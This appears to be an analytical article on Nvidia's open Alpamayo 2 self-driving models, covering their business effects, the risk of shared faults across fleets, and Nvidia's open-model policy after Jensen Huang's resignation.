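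An open model can make a fleet more useful, but it doesn't supply one. A carmaker that already collects video could use Alpamayo 2 Super to search millions of clips for a worker directing traffic or a mattress on the road, then train on what it finds. Mercedes-Benz could do this on a scale a start-up couldn't match.

The release includes tools for organising and simulating tests, but each carmaker still has to validate its own version in its own car. A robotaxi service also needs people to help stranded cars, clean and charge them, deal with the police and obtain permits. The release doesn't provide any of this, though Uber and Bolt know some of the work from their existing businesses.

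Musk is therefore right about what an open model leaves out, but his timetable is less convincing. He assumed that carmakers would wait for the software to work before fitting the hardware, but Mercedes-Benz had already put cameras and an Nvidia computer in the CLA. The delays at JLR and Lucid support his view that established companies move slowly. But Tesla also runs robotaxis, and it could face competition in that business much sooner, since Uber and Nvidia plan to start their Californian service in the first half of 2027.

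### Who gains and who may lose

Universities have gained most clearly. Before Alpamayo, academic groups could rarely examine a large driving model built by a company. Dozens of researchers have now pruned, attacked and tested one. They don't need to validate a car, so what the release leaves out hardly affects them.

Suppliers can also benefit, because they often need just one part of a driving system, such as a program that labels recordings or warns of unusual scenes. With an open model, they don't have to train the underlying model themselves, and Nvidia argues that this makes such products affordable. A supplier's product also needs less validation when it controls fewer of the car's decisions.

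Smaller carmakers have a harder choice. The weights are free, but safety tests cost about as much for a carmaker that sells 20,000 cars as for one that sells two million. Lucid, for example, chose Nvidia's complete driving software for its midsize cars. The open models may help a small carmaker mainly in price negotiations. Wayve or Mobileye can't charge as much for their systems if the carmaker could plausibly build its own from Alpamayo. The same threat limits what Nvidia can charge for the Stack, although Nvidia would probably still sell the carmaker the computer.

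Companies that sell driving software may lose business, especially those whose main product is a general driving model or a labelling service. Companies that sell a tested system with support face less risk, because the download doesn't include one. Even so, Mobileye may now have to compete to supply Volkswagen's ID. Buzz AD. Volkswagen presented the vehicle with Mobileye's driving system in 2025, but the version it showed with Hyperion in October 2026 can accept different systems.

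Nvidia said in August that its open models strengthen competition. This is plausible for driving systems, since more companies can now afford to build one. It is less plausible for the underlying models, because companies that sell them have to compete with a free product from a company that makes its money from other products. If several of these sellers gave up, carmakers would have fewer alternatives to Nvidia, which could later release weaker open models or charge more for its chips. Nothing Nvidia has done so far suggests that it plans to do this, and in August it loosened its terms by changing to a permissive licence.

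### One model's faults in many fleets

If many carmakers build on the same model, their cars may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten carmakers each have a driving model with a 5% chance of misreading a certain kind of roadworks. If all ten models are copies of one and one car misreads the roadworks, the other carmakers' cars would probably misread them too, which is less likely if the models are separate.

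| | Ten separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of carmakers affected | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten are affected | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

Sharing a model makes the worst case much worse, though it doesn't raise the average number of carmakers affected by a failure. A dangerous set of roadworks in a city would cause trouble for one or two brands if each had its own model, but if they shared one, every brand using it might have to stop its cars on the same day. Real cases would fall in between, because fine-tuning on different data makes the copies differ.

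Faults can also spread to cars that contain none of Nvidia's weights, if their models were trained on Alpamayo's labels. Attacks may carry over as well. An attacker could use the public weights to design a road sign that confuses Alpamayo, then try the sign on cars whose models derive from Alpamayo.

The simulator may be an even more serious source of shared mistakes. If a carmaker trains with Alpamayo's labels and tests in AlpaSim, both could have the same blind spot, so the test wouldn't reveal the fault. Using another company's simulator or a second labelling model would reduce this risk at moderate cost, because it would be less likely to have the same blind spot. A conventional safety layer helps for the same reason.

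Carmakers that use the same supplier already share its faults. Takata's defective airbags led to recalls by more than a dozen carmakers. Companies that buy driving software from Mobileye or Momenta run the same risk, and they can't inspect the model. Few carmakers can afford to develop their own, so for most the realistic choice is whether to share a model they can inspect.

Open inspection has already found faults in Alpamayo's explanations and AlpaSim's scoring. Outsiders can't examine the Alpamayo Stack in the same way.

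Sharing a model can also speed up the discovery of faults. If one fleet would take ten months on average to run into a particular fault, ten similar fleets would take about one month between them. This helps only if the company that finds the fault tells the others, and OpenMDW-1.1 doesn't require it to. A carmaker might prefer to keep quiet about a crash, or about a fix that gives it an advantage. Aviation has reporting systems for sharing such information, and users of a shared driving model would need something similar.

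Faults are also easier to find than to fix. Nvidia can release a corrected model, but it can't update a carmaker's fine-tuned copy, which may be two versions old. The carmaker has to repeat the fine-tuning, distillation and tests with the corrected model. Some carmakers will do this quickly and others may not do it at all, as often happens with security flaws in open-source software.

Researchers are also limited in what they can learn from the weights, because Nvidia hasn't released most of the data it uses to train the models. *Jensen Huang Makes Case for Nvidia Self-Driving Solution* quotes Huang as saying in January that Nvidia open-sources this data as well as the models, because only then can people "truly trust how the models came to be". That is a good argument for releasing the rest. Without it, an outsider who finds that Alpamayo ignores a certain kind of road worker can't check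 whether such workers were missing from the recordings or whether the model failed to learn from them.

Openness probably makes a widely used model safer than an equally widely used closed one, because there is good evidence that outsiders find flaws. But it doesn't make a single shared model safer than several independent ones. Regulators could reduce the risk from shared faults by asking each carmaker which base model, labels and simulator it used. They would then know which carmakers to warn if one of these turned out to be faulty.

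### The open-model policy after Huang's resignation

Huang resigned as president, chief executive and board member on 12 November 2026, with immediate effect. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement. It made Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, interim chief executive and began looking inside and outside the company for a permanent successor. Harvey Jones, the new board chair, said that operations, customer commitments and the product roadmap should continue without interruption.

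Nvidia hasn't announced any change to its open-model policy since then. Five days after the resignation, it still listed the agreement to buy Hugging Face among the quarter's achievements, according to the text of its results in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. In early December it extended Alpamayo 2 Edge to industrial vehicles and published the robotics version. These steps show that Kress hasn't stopped the programme, but Nvidia must have prepared most of them while Huang was in charge, so they are weak evidence of what it will do over the next few years.

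Nvidia's policy of opening its models has lost its most prominent advocate in Huang, who had recently helped write an open letter on the importance of open weights and defended them in public when investors were worried. But a new chief executive will still have a commercial incentive to keep giving away software that needs data centres, as long as Nvidia earns more than 90% of its revenue from them.

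A successor who disagreed could keep the next Alpamayo model closed or return to a non-commercial licence. Withdrawing the existing models would be much harder, because thousands of developers already have copies and the licence has no end date. A carmaker that builds on Alpamayo should therefore plan for the possibility that it won't get later versions for free.
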